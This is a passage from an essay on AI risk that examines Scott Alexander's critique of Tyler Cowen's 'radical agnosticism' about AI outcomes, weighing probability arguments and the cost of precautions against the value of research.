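Another way to dismiss the risk is to refuse to estimate it. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander describes people who say that nobody can predict anything about a situation, and then conclude that it will be fine. He calls this the *safe uncertainty fallacy*. He mainly criticizes the economist Tyler Cowen, who writes the blog Marginal Revolution.

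Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, argues that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of AI, just as nobody at the beginning of the printing press or of fossil fuels had any real idea what they would lead to. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as fairly unlikely. He also thinks that people who keep arguing about the future talk themselves into pessimism, because destruction is easy to describe and how everything might hold together is hard to see.

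Alexander responds by imagining a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. We would have no idea what the aliens wanted, and hardly anyone would find that reassuring. He tries three reconstructions of Cowen's reasoning and rejects them all.

- Perhaps things rarely kill humanity, so we should assume that AI won't. But nobody has a record for alien starships or for AI more capable than people, and the answer depends on which past cases we count.
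- Perhaps extinction is only one of 100 possible outcomes, so it has a 1% chance. But the outcomes needn't be equally likely, and anybody could lower the figure by inventing more harmless ones. People who slice a risk into hours to get it below a cut-off are using much the same trick.
- Perhaps we should treat a danger as zero until someone proves it. Alexander recalls doctors who said early in the coronavirus outbreak that there was "no evidence" of spread between humans, when nobody had yet studied the question.

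Alexander puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33% and asks for Cowen's number, since "distant possibility" could mean almost anything. He also says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% chance. This rule isn't much help either. Such a person could apply it to three claims about the year 2100: that AI has killed everyone, that people are alive and better off because of AI, and that people are alive but no better off. At most one of these can be true, so their chances can't total more than 100%, but the rule gives each 50%, for a total of 150%.

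Cowen's case for going ahead with AI depends only partly on his agnosticism. He considers the objection that nobody would board a plane if they were radically uncertain whether it could land. He answers that staying on the ground isn't an option, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change that people are used to is ending anyway. He also argues that AI might bring immense benefits and help with other existential risks, and that if America waits, China may build it instead. He supports work on making AI do what people intend, and has funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures. Alexander's reply quotes neither the answer about the plane nor the support for safety work.

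This is a reasonable argument about what to do, and someone could accept it even if they thought the danger was large. Its success depends on how the risks of going ahead compare with the risks of waiting, so it requires at least rough estimates of both. Cowen's agnosticism rules out such estimates, yet he is confident that the good will considerably outweigh the bad.

Cowen has also objected to the cost of precautions. In an interview linked from *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), he argued that the worriers need a more convincing case and are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state. If he is right about the cost, society should demand a higher probability before restricting AI. In the earlier example, raising the cost of precautions from $10 trillion to $100 trillion raises the minimum probability that justifies them from 1 in 800 to 1 in 80. But the value of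 a perfect study falls only from $7.99 trillion to $7.9 trillion, so someone who dreads heavy regulation has almost as much reason as anyone else to want the research.
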